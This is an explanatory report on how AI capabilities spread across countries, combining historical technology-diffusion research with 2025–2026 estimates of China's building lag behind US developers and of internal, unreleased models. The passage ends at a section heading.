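# Cross-country lags between AI capability and deployment, and what they mean for safety

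## What does it mean for a country to lag in AI?

Technology diffusion is the spread of an invention's use to people, firms and countries that had no part in making it. Economists have measured it since the 1950s, first for farm seed and factory machines, and later for telephones, computers and other technologies. In the newer case of artificial intelligence (AI), a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable systems. People in other countries gain the right to use those systems at different times. Some then use them for difficult work every day, while others hardly use them at all.

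The *capability frontier* is the best performance any AI system has shown by a given date. How far a country lags behind it depends on whether we measure what its developers can build, what its residents may lawfully use, or how its offices and hospitals use AI.

Many economists class AI with electricity as a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that keeps improving and is useful across most of the economy. Countries adopt such a technology at different times for different uses. Hotels may have electric lighting long before factories run on electric motors. Similarly, a ministry that uses AI to translate letters may not trust the same model with a budget until much later.

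### From a laboratory to a hospital abroad

Suppose that in month 0 a company in country A trains a model that can diagnose patients from their full records, including scans, as reliably as a senior specialist. The company tests the model, uses it in-house and fixes what it can. In month 6 it starts selling the model in country A.

Country B has no company that builds such models. Its health regulator wants to know where the patient data will go, and the seller is slow to hire local lawyers, so the model becomes lawful to use there only in month 24. B's *access lag*, the time between a system's first release anywhere and its lawful availability in a given country, is 18 months. A hospital in B then needs another six months to connect the model to its records, train its doctors and settle who is liable for a mistake. The first patient gets an AI-assisted diagnosis in month 30, so B's *adoption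 lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, is 30 months.

Two years later the hospital in B may still ask the model for a second opinion on a few scans a week, while a hospital in A sends it every case. The two differ in *intensity of use*, which is how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, and for how demanding work. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2013) illustrates this with credit cards. Card payments per head equal the share of people who have a card multiplied by the number of payments each cardholder makes, so two countries where everyone has a card can still differ widely in payments per head. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) reports a similar gap in AI, based on OpenAI's own usage data, with a threefold difference between countries in use per person of the more advanced abilities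 of the company's models.

Meanwhile, developers in country C have been working on the same problem, and in month 14 their own model matches the one from A. A country's *building lag* is the time between another country's developers reaching a capability and its own developers matching it. C's building lag behind A is 14 months, which is also A's *lead* over C.

These delays overlap, so they cannot be added together. The adoption lag already includes the access lag and the months before release. The building lag runs at the same time and, if it ends early enough, can shorten the adoption lag. If C's developers let anyone download their model in month 16, and B's regulator accepts it, the hospital can start using it in month 22 instead of waiting for A's product. B's access lag for A's system is still 18 months, but its adoption lag for the capability falls from 30 months to 22.

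Much confusion about which countries are behind comes from mixing up points on this path. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in forecasts. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They note that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

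### The lag inside the leading country

In the example, the six months before release delay country A's own hospitals as much as anyone abroad. Real developers also hold models back before release. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4, a precedent that *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites.

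In a more recent and better-dated case, staff at Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, could use an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's abilities and test results, followed on 7 April and described it as the company's most capable model to date. At that point only selected organisations could use it. In June the company released a newer model in two forms. Anthropic says Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a small number of trusted partners. A country can therefore have access to a product and still lag in access to some of the model's abilities. For example, a ministry abroad that wanted help finding holes in its own software could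 lawfully use Fable 5 and still lack the capability it needed.

Developers use their models before releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was in wide internal use during the later stages of its development. Anthropic put the average productivity gain among its staff at fourfold. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the company's Astra model had probably been its biggest competitive advantage before general release, and that some plans had moved forward by six months (quoted in *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty, 2026). Neither a company's figure about itself nor a manager's social media post settles the size of the effect, but it seems plausible that the period before release can lengthen the lead that comes after it.

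Some models may never be released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes models that a company uses internally before releasing them from models that it only ever uses internally. In August 2026, Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed an unreleased model in one of its risk reports. Three months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, used more than two dozen sources to describe staff who were worried about what their employers had built. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public release. Twenty answers are a weak basis for a forecast, but they do suggest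 that people in the field regard keeping models internal as normal.

Outsiders can test only the AI models they can access, so published estimates of one country's lead over another leave out the models that companies hold back. The true American lead over China is longer than the published one if American companies hold back more than Chinese companies do, and shorter if they hold back less.

### Horizontal and vertical gaps

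Even with perfect data, we can describe the gap between two countries in two ways. On a chart of AI use over time, the *horizontal gap* is the time between one country reaching a level of use and the other reaching it. The *vertical gap* is the difference between their levels on a given date.

Comin and Mestieri give two real examples of horizontal gaps, which they call usage lags. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per head as the United States last did in 1949, a gap of 41 years. In 2002, Spain had about as many personal computers per head as the United States had in 1989, a gap of 13 years.

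The two kinds of gap can move differently because adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. One explanation is that people learn about a technology from those who already have it, and at the start there are not many of those. The standard formula is the logistic curve,

L(t) = c / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where L(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted by time t, c is the share that adoption approaches in the long run, b is the speed and a places the curve on the calendar. Take two countries with the same ceiling, 100% of hospitals, and the same speed, b = 1 per year. The leading country passes the halfway mark in year 5 (a = −5) and the following country in year 7 (a = −7). Apart from the two-year delay their histories are identical.

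| Year | Leading country | Following country | Vertical gap | Horizontal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1% | 4 points | 2 years |
| 3 | 12% | 2% | 10 points | 2 years |
| 4 | 27% | 5% | 22 points | 2 years |
| 5 | 50% | 12% | 38 points | 2 years |
| 6 | 73% | 27% | 46 points | 2 years |
| 7 | 88% | 50% | 38 points | 2 years |
| 8 | 95% | 73% | 22 points | 2 years |

Between years 2 and 6 the vertical gap grows more than tenfold, so by that measure the following country is falling further behind. The delay between the two countries doesn't change, and the gap grows only because the leader has reached the steep part of the curve while the follower is still on the flat part. After year 6 the gap closes again, without either country doing anything to close it. In relative terms the follower was catching up all along, because the leader has about seven times its share in year 2 and under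 three times in year 6.

Real data can also show a gap as stable, closing or widening, depending on the measure. *Different Statistical Measures Provide Different Perspectives on Digital Divide* (Sicherl, 2003) compares internet use in North America and Western Europe from 1998 to 2005, with projections for the later years. North America led by about 200 users per 1,000 people in both 1998 and 2005, while its percentage lead fell from 194% to 36%. Its lead in time rose from 3.0 years to 4.2 because Western Europe took longer over each step. Going from 400 to 500 users per 1,000, for example, took North America 1.2 years and Western Europe 1.6.

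The toy example also assumes that both countries end up at the same level. If the following country instead levels off at 50% of hospitals, the horizontal gap grows from under three years early on to about six in year 11, and then by roughly a year every year, because the follower is slowly approaching a level that the leader passed long ago. Dolničar (2008), in *Application of an integral methodological approach to measuring the dynamics*, calls the first outcome normalisation (everyone ends up near full use) and the second stratification (some groups stop lower). In the early years of a technology, which is where AI is now, it is almost impossible to tell which one is under way.

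A gap in usage between two countries on a single date is weak evidence about how intensively each uses a technology. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, fit one common curve to each technology and let each country's version shift sideways or up and down. The sideways shift gives the adoption lag, which averaged 42 years across their 25 technologies, and the vertical shift gives the intensity of use. Separating the two requires data from a long stretch of the curve. If a survey shows that half of one country's workers use AI and a tenth of another's do, the gap could reflect a short delay that will soon close or a permanent difference.

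### Routes across a border, and barriers

A model can reach country B by more than one route. The most common is *access through a company's servers*. The user sends a request over the internet to a model running on machines that the developer or a cloud company controls, and only the answer comes back. The company can watch for misuse, change the model overnight or cut off a whole country.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model, and users can alter it. The developer cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Only some open-weight models are open source, a stricter label that also requires things like published code and training data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, International AI Safety Report,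 2026).

*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. Developers do it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A rival with ordinary server access can try it too, so selling a model's outputs abroad may also shorten a building lag there.

Governments and owners can block or slow these routes. An *export control* requires a government licence before anyone can transfer a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The technology may be a finished model or the chips needed to train and run one. A control on chips can therefore affect building lags and, if chips are scarce enough, intensity of use.

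Three forms of intellectual property matter here, as do licences, which owners use to let others use their property. A *patent* gives an inventor the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention, usually for twenty years, in exchange for publishing how it works. It applies only in the countries that grant it, so a firm elsewhere may read the patent and use the method.

*Copyright* gives the creators of original works exclusive rights to use, copy and distribute them. It affects AI mainly through training data, which includes vast amounts of other people's writing, pictures and code. Some countries have a *text-and-data-mining exception*, which lets developers copy works for computer analysis without the owner's permission.

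A *trade secret* is information, such as a training method or the parameters of an unreleased model, that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. Legal protection has no fixed term, but it ends if the secret gets out. The owner has no claim against a rival who works out the same thing independently.

A *licence* is an owner's permission to use something on stated terms. Open-weight models normally come with one, and its terms may exclude certain uses or users. (The government licence under an export control is a different thing with the same name.)

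### Why a lag can help or harm

Uneven diffusion could affect AI safety through competitive pressure, safety norms and regulatory reach. The direction of the effect is not obvious for any of the three.

Competitive pressure is the push developers and governments feel to move faster because a rival might get there first. At worst, it produces what Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom, in which competitors drop more and more safety precautions to gain an advantage. A long lead might relieve the pressure, since a company two years ahead can take three extra months for testing and stay ahead. But a long lead also gives the country behind a reason to spend heavily and skip steps, and gives the leader a reason to guard what it has.

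Safety norms are the practices that developers, users and regulators treat as standard, such as testing a model before release or reporting accidents. A country that adopts AI late can copy practices that others learned from their mistakes, but it can also receive a model without those practices. For example, when a hospital downloads an open-weight model, the developer's servers don't monitor its use, and the hospital may have nobody on staff who knows what the original tests found.

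Regulatory reach here means the range of conduct that a country's rules can actually affect. This includes conduct abroad if the country passes an *extraterritorial rule*, one that binds people or companies outside its borders.

A country that hosts the leading companies can attach conditions to everything they serve from their machines. The shorter the building lag elsewhere, the more easily users can switch to a supplier not bound by those conditions. A country far behind has little influence over developers unless they want access to its market. It has even less influence over unreleased models, although *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that companies' internal choices about those models shape which products appear later and when.

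A country's lag is also an ambiguous guide to how much time it has to prepare. The *adaptation buffer* is the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, in which people can prepare defences. The hospital in country B can use its 30 months to study other hospitals' errors, train doctors and write rules on liability. But if the model breaks into computer networks instead of diagnosing patients, an attacker in country A or C does not need it to be lawful in B. B's ministries may face attacks before their own staff have used the tools that would help to stop them.

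Sarma and colleagues conclude from this difference that safety and security measures should follow what models can do, because a dangerous capability can have consequences before many people use it, while policy on jobs and education has more time and can follow observed economic effects. Under this rule, a lagging country's need for security measures begins when a laboratory elsewhere builds a model with a dangerous capability, possibly months before anyone outside the laboratory hears of the model.

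## How long did earlier technologies take to cross borders?

Over the last two centuries, countries have on average started using a new technology about 45 years after its invention. Comin and Hobijn (2010) estimated this in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, which covers 166 countries and 15 technologies, from steamships and railways to personal computers and the internet.

The lag has been shrinking for a long time. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) put the average lag at 47 years and found that a technology that appeared ten years later had, on average, a lag 4.3 years shorter. The trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after, so neither computers nor post-war globalisation can have started it.

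Most of this evidence comes from one dataset, CHAT (Cross-Country Historical Adoption of Technology), which Comin and Hobijn built with Emilie Rovito. It covers 104 technologies in more than 150 countries. It mostly records quantities, such as the number of telephones, tonnes of steel made in electric furnaces, or kilometres passengers travelled by rail. For many countries, the series begins some time after the technology arrived and the date of first use was not recorded, so researchers have to infer the lag from the shape of the series.

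### Dating an arrival that nobody recorded

Comin and Mestieri's chart of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy clearly shows the sideways and vertical shifts described earlier. On a logarithmic scale, the countries' curves look like copies of a single curve, shifted right where telephones arrived later and down where people use fewer of them relative to their income.

This is not the S-curve of the hospital example, which shows a share of users and so cannot pass 100%. CHAT counts total use, which can keep growing when every office already has a telephone. In their survey of the field, Comin and Mestieri report that the S-curve fitted badly in 53% of the 3,921 cases where a fair test was possible. Their alternative, in its simplest form, is

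y(t) = v + g·t + k·ln(t − τ − D),

where y(t) is the logarithm of use in year t, τ is the year of invention and D is the country's adoption lag. The country's vertical position is v. The steady trend g and the strength of the bend k are the same for every country.

The expression t − τ − D is the number of years since the technology arrived in a country. Its logarithm rises quickly at first and then ever more slowly, which makes it possible to estimate D. For example, the telephone was invented in 1876 (τ = 1876), so by 1936 a country with a lag of 10 years has had telephones for 50 years, and a country with a lag of 50 years has had them for 10. The logarithm is then growing five times as fast in the second country. An economist who has only the curves around 1936 can work out when each one began from how fast it is flattening. The level of use does not affect this estimate. It goes into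 v, from which Comin and Mestieri calculate intensity of use.

The full version also allows for income, wages and broad trends in groups of countries. It takes the common parameters from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest and most reliable records, and applies them everywhere else.

Comin and Hobijn's example is the tonnage of steam and motor merchant ships. They measure from 1788, the year of the first American steamboat patent, and estimate that the technology arrived in the United States in 1813, in Argentina in 1868, in Japan in 1901 and in Nigeria in 1959. Japan had a larger fleet than Argentina, but its curve was steeper, so its estimated arrival date is later. The curve explains only 14% of the variation in the Japanese series because no smooth curve can follow the near-total destruction of the country's merchant fleet in the Second World War.

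Technologies keep changing after they arrive. Economists call the successive versions *vintages*, and in Comin and Mestieri's model the vintages in use in a country in year t are those in the interval

[τ, t − D].

A country with a lag of D years uses every version of a technology from the original invention up to the one that was newest D years ago. For the telephone, the average lag was 49 years. A country with that lag has no telephones until 1925, and in 1950 it uses versions from 1876 to 1901. D is therefore both how long the country waits for the first version and how far it then stays behind the newest one. In the model, the two are equal and constant, which doesn't fit a country that waits 49 years and then buys the most modern telephone exchange available.

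### Spindles, telephones and the internet

Comin and Mestieri studied 25 technologies in 139 countries and found the average lag of 42 years mentioned earlier. The average for individual technologies ranged from 130 years for mechanised cotton spindles to 6 years for the internet.

| Technology | Invention | Average lag | Range of lags (10th to 90th percentile) | Average intensity of use (Western countries = 100%) |
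|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 years | 58 to 171 years | 83% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years | 4 to 92 years | 34% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years | 16 to 71 years | 48% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years | 6 to 65 years | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years | 11 to 17 years | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years | 1 to 9 years | 47% |

Across all technologies and countries, the lag at the 90th percentile is about ten times the lag at the 10th. For intensity of use, the ratio is eight. Comin and Hobijn attribute 54% of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and 18% to differences between countries, with the rest shared or unexplained.

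Comin and Mestieri put average intensity in non-Western countries at 47% of the level in their "Western" group, which has 17 members, including Japan. That average, like the percentages in the table, appears to include the Western countries themselves. If so, the gap for non-Western countries is wider than 47% suggests.

### Arrival converged and use diverged

The most important result for AI is that newer technologies reached poor countries much sooner than older ones had, but poor countries used them less relative to rich countries. On Comin and Mestieri's fitted trend lines, a technology from 1820 typically reached Western countries after about 37 years and other countries after about 79. For a technology from 1983, the lags were about 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from four decades to three or four years. Over the same period, fitted intensity of use outside the West fell from 55%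 of the Western level to about 24%.

Regional figures also show arrival times converging. Comin and Hobijn estimate that sub-Saharan Africa got the telegraph 30 years later than the average country and the telephone 10 years later, but the most recent technologies only one or two years later. Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan often had longer lags than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies from before 1950, but got later ones about as quickly as the rich countries did.

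To see what the two trends could do to incomes, Comin and Mestieri fed them into a model of economic growth. Between 1820 and 2000, the ratio of Western to non-Western income per head grew by a factor of 3.9. In the simulation it grows by a factor of 2.9, which the authors call 75% of the actual increase. (They divide one factor by the other. Compared as yearly growth rates, 0.60 percentage points against 0.75, the share is 80%.)

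Long lags account for half of the simulated divergence in the nineteenth century, when most of the world did not yet have the machines of the Industrial Revolution. In the twentieth century, shrinking lags narrowed income gaps, but growing differences in intensity more than offset this. When intensity is held at its pre-industrial level in the simulation, relative incomes in 2000 are almost the same as in 1820.

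A simulation like this shows that the trends are large enough to matter, but not that they caused the divergence, because the model is built so that technology drives income. Poverty can also limit the use of technology. Comin and Mestieri try to remove that effect by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to income, and the divergence remains when they let demand rise faster than income.

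Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that within a typical technology, countries' levels of use converged by about 4% a year in the same dataset. This is compatible with the divergence. A country far behind in telephones gains on the leaders over the decades, but the gap that remains in the long run is larger for the telephone than it was for the spindle.

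The newest estimates suggest that the divergence may have ended. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extend the analysis to 31 technologies. They find an average lag of 41 years and an average intensity in developing economies of 53% of the level in advanced ones, both close to the earlier estimates. But for technologies introduced after 1990, they find that intensity is converging. For 4G mobile networks, intensity in developing economies is 135% of the advanced level.

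This finding rests on three technologies, the 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and on a measure that counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal, even those without a phone. The figures are good evidence that masts now go up quickly almost everywhere, but weak evidence of how much people use the networks.

Fink and colleagues' findings on green technologies are a reason not to assume that newer technologies always spread faster. The average lag is 56 years for solar power and 37 for electric cars. These figures depend heavily on the starting point, which is a 1954 laboratory cell for solar power and a 1973 General Motors prototype for electric cars. Neither was close to a product most people would have bought. Estimates for AI have the same problem, since a lag counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 will be decades shorter than one counted from the first neural networks.

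### What goes with early adoption

Income is the most dependable predictor of how far a country lags. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) showed this without a model of diffusion. For ten technologies in 185 countries, it measured the horizontal gap described earlier, the number of years since the United States had the same use per head. In 1970, 32 of the 112 countries with data had no more cars per head than the United States had in 1908, when Ford sold its first Model T. Countries far behind in income were generally far behind in all ten technologies.

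The same countries also tended to be late each time. Those furthest behind in electricity in 1950 were mostly the ones furthest behind in personal computers in 2002. There were exceptions, such as South Korea, which was 48 years behind the United States in electricity but only two years behind in computers. Singapore's lag fell from 42 years to zero.

Studies surveyed by Comin and Mestieri also link early adoption to education, trade and past experience. In one, countries where an extra 1% of the population had schooling beyond primary level imported about 1% more computers, after allowing for income. In another, which covers some 25 technologies in advanced economies, secondary enrolment predicted adoption until 1970 but not afterwards. Countries that were 12–15% more open to trade were only about 1% ahead in adoption.

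Experience with an older technology helped countries adopt its successor, even after controlling for income, education, trade and institutions. This goes against the popular idea of leapfrogging, in which a country without the old system finds it easier to move to the new one. Over much longer periods, a country that was advanced in one sector tended to stay advanced in it, even relative to the rest of its own economy. Comin and Mestieri take this as a sign that practical know-how from using earlier machines makes the next ones easier to adopt.

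Countries also adopt a technology faster when nearby countries have it. One study in the survey estimates that the help a country gets from adopters elsewhere falls by 73% with every 1,000 kilometres of distance. The effect of distance fades as a technology spreads, which fits an explanation based on knowledge better than one based on shipping costs. Politics also matters when a new technology threatens the owners of an old one. Democracy and effective courts were associated with faster adoption, especially of technologies that had a close older rival, perhaps because these institutions make it harder for the rival's producers to lobby for barriers.

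Nearly all of these results are correlations. In an early version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2006) wrote that where lags matter, poor education and closed trade largely determine them. Two years later, with many more countries in the sample, they said that explaining the lags was beyond the paper's goals. One of the few studies with a claim to causation used changes in Canadian school-leaving laws. It found that finishing high school raised a worker's chance of using a computer at work by 37 percentage points but had no clear effect on the use of computer-controlled machines. Because the study covers individuals in one rich country, it does little to explain why lags differ between countries such as Nigeria and Japan.

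### How much weight can the averages bear?

The studies behind the successive estimates of 47, 45, 42 and 41 years share most of their data and their method, so the estimates don't strongly confirm one another.

Comin and Mestieri chose major technologies with good data from both rich and poor countries, so their sample also leaves out anything that stayed in a handful of countries. Their average lag of 42 years therefore covers only technologies that did arrive. Usable estimates for old technologies are also scarcest in poor countries, where the lags were probably longest, and Comin and Hobijn suspect that this makes poor countries look faster to adopt technologies than they were.

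Another reason for caution about recent technologies is that Comin and Hobijn's data stop in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 could not show a lag of more than 20 years in those data, even if some countries adopted it much later. This cutoff must shorten the measured lags for the internet and mobile phones, but it can't explain the whole downward trend, which was already clear among technologies that had a century or more to spread.

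Only 65% of Comin and Mestieri's estimates, and 57% of Fink and colleagues', were precise and plausible enough to use. Some of the rest implied that a country had adopted a technology long before its invention. This happened where the records were noisy or began too late, and in some African countries where civil war or decolonisation had disrupted the series. The model also depends on the curve having the same curvature in every country. Comin and Mestieri's test did not reject this in 94% of cases, compared with 69% in an earlier test by Comin and Hobijn.

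The two trends held in every alternative specification that Comin and Mestieri tried. Individual estimates varied more, especially for intensity, where the estimates from one specification had a correlation of only 0.57 with the originals. It seems reasonable to trust the direction of the trends, treat the averages as rough, and put little weight on the estimated lag for any single technology in a single country.

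### Will AI follow the same pattern?

AI can spread over a network that already exists, whereas the telephone needed a new one. A user abroad needs a device and an internet connection, but nobody has to build a factory or lay track in the user's country first. Fink and colleagues report that the United States accounted for more than 70% of generative AI traffic at launch and about 25% a month later. In many countries, then, the lag before first use of a simple chatbot was only weeks.

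New versions can arrive just as quickly. A telephone company had to replace its exchange to get the next vintage, whereas a customer who uses a model through the developer's servers can have the new version on the day of its release. In the notation above, D can be close to zero for every vintage. It can also rise suddenly if a developer or a government withholds the newest model, and estimates that treat D as constant can't account for that. The 25 historical technologies include no medicines, which companies launch and patent country by country, so the averages are a poor guide to deliberate delays.

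The more radical argument, described by Sarma and colleagues, is that highly capable systems could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own use. For example, a clinic with no software staff could ask the system to connect itself to the patient records and teach the nurses how to use it. Skills were scarce in the places that adopted computers late. If AI supplies some of those skills, it could narrow the gap between countries in how intensively they use the technology, as well as in when it arrives.

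Sarma and colleagues list regulatory approval, liability, infrastructure and the time it takes to reorganise a workplace as factors that slow adoption. A hospital that gets instant diagnoses gains little if patients still wait three weeks for a scan. Automating physical work also requires building robots. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity. One explanation is that firms must first spend heavily on training and new ways of working, and they bear these costs long before output rises. Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to national power, arguing that the countries that gained most from past technologies were those that spread them widely.

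Sarma and colleagues also cite evidence on AI itself, including a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools and a Danish study that found little effect on the labour market. This evidence covers systems from 2025 and earlier, which were far weaker than today's, so it is a poor reason to expect slow diffusion now.

Electricity also directly limits AI deployment. The servers may be abroad, but a clinic's own computers need power and a reliable connection, and poor countries got electricity later than rich ones and use less of it.

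The internet is probably the closest precedent. Like AI, it was a general-purpose technology that spread partly over existing infrastructure, in its case telephone lines. It reached countries after an average of six years, faster than any other technology in Comin and Mestieri's sample, but the average intensity of use was only 47% of the Western level. If AI follows the same pattern, it will quickly reach almost every country where suppliers and governments allow it, but large differences in use will remain. AI systems that install themselves are the best reason to expect smaller differences. But nobody has established why the intensity gap opened, so we can't be confident that such systems would remove the cause.

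Both sides expect AI to arrive quickly, so counting users won't show which side is right. Better evidence would be heavy use for difficult work, such as in hospitals and tax offices, in countries with few trained staff and a poor record with earlier technologies.

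## How far behind are other countries in building and using AI?

Chinese developers were roughly four to eight months behind American ones for most of 2026, and developers in other countries have mostly been further behind. Countries rank very differently in AI use. In Microsoft's figures for late 2025, the United States ranked 24th in the share of people who use AI, far below the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

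### Turning test scores into months

No single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) can track the gap between two countries for long, because once the best models solve nearly all the tasks, their scores are too similar to show which is better. Epoch AI, a research institute that follows trends in AI, therefore combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The approach comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which adapts a method used in educational testing to compare students who took different tests.

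Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

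Epoch estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores. It leaves out who made each model, when, and with how much computing power, so it doesn't assume that American models lead or that newer ones are better. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150.

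To convert points to months, Epoch takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and finds the last date on which the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. On 1 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with 145.3 points. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, has 146.8, just outside the one-point margin. China's building lag on 1 December, measured as a horizontal gap, was therefore about seven and a half months. The vertical gap that day was almost 9 points, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154.

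Epoch repeats this for every day since 2023. The lag averages 7 months and ranges from 4 to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed the 14-month-old GPT-4. The newest models in these data are from December 2025.

According to Epoch, American developers built every model at the frontier in that period. However, its data list Google DeepMind's models as both American and British, so Britain shares part of the American lead.

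The same data give a rough estimate of France's lag. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored 134.9, about level with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was six and a half months older. The best Chinese models at the time scored more than 4 points higher than Mistral's, even though this lag is close to China's average. The French score is uncertain, with a plausible range of 125 to 136. In the Emirates, the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-40B trailed GPT-4 by about 22 points when it came out in 2023. Most countries have no developer that builds such models, so their lag in building them can't be measured.

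### Estimates from 2026

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the parameters, while the leading American models are closed. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is therefore a reasonable estimate of China's lag behind the United States. It is inexact because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released some open-weight models.

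In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of 4 months since January. This figure uses a more generous test than the earlier 7-month one, so the difference between them doesn't show that China nearly halved its lag. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to 6 months.

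The gap in index scores over those months averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The index rose 20 points in the 13.5 months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take five to six months, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

Government testers have made their own estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open and closed models on cyberattack tasks. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated an ECI score for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further results for particular skills.

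| Date | What the comparison covers | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and US models, general capability | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average (6 on the stricter test) | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general capability | About 8 months | CAISI |
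| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber capability | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models, general capability | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber capability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Some of the spread in the table comes from the choice of tasks. AISI's range of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, comes from two kinds of test. On short, narrow cyber tasks, the model did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. If this holds more widely, the lag is longer for the sustained work that matters most to employers and attackers.

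### Is China catching up?

China is much closer to the United States in AI capability than it was in 2023, but slightly further behind than in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), puts the gap between American and Chinese models at about 26 index points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 163 and Kimi K3 scores 158, a gap of 5. SCSP read most of these values off a chart, so a difference of a point or two means little.

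Analysts disagree about the trend even for a single model. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that CAISI showed the gap widening in spring 2026 while an independent index showed it roughly constant, and suggested that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. That is a reason to look for other measurements, but CAISI's estimate of 8 months is fairly close to Epoch's stricter estimate of 6 for the same period, and it describes one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rather than the average of five months.

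Other reports suggest that almost no gap remains. Business Today (2026) reported that, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the performance gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

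These percentages are consistent with a lag of several months. On the ECI scores that scaling01 used, 160 for Fable 5 and 155.5 for Kimi K3, the American lead is also under 3%, yet scaling01 puts Kimi K3 more than four months behind. The percentage depends on where the scale starts, so a small percentage lead on a capability score is a poor guide to how long the follower needs to catch up. If Epoch had fixed its two reference models at 30 and 50 points instead of 130 and 150, the same lead would be 8%.

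### Why the published lag may be too short

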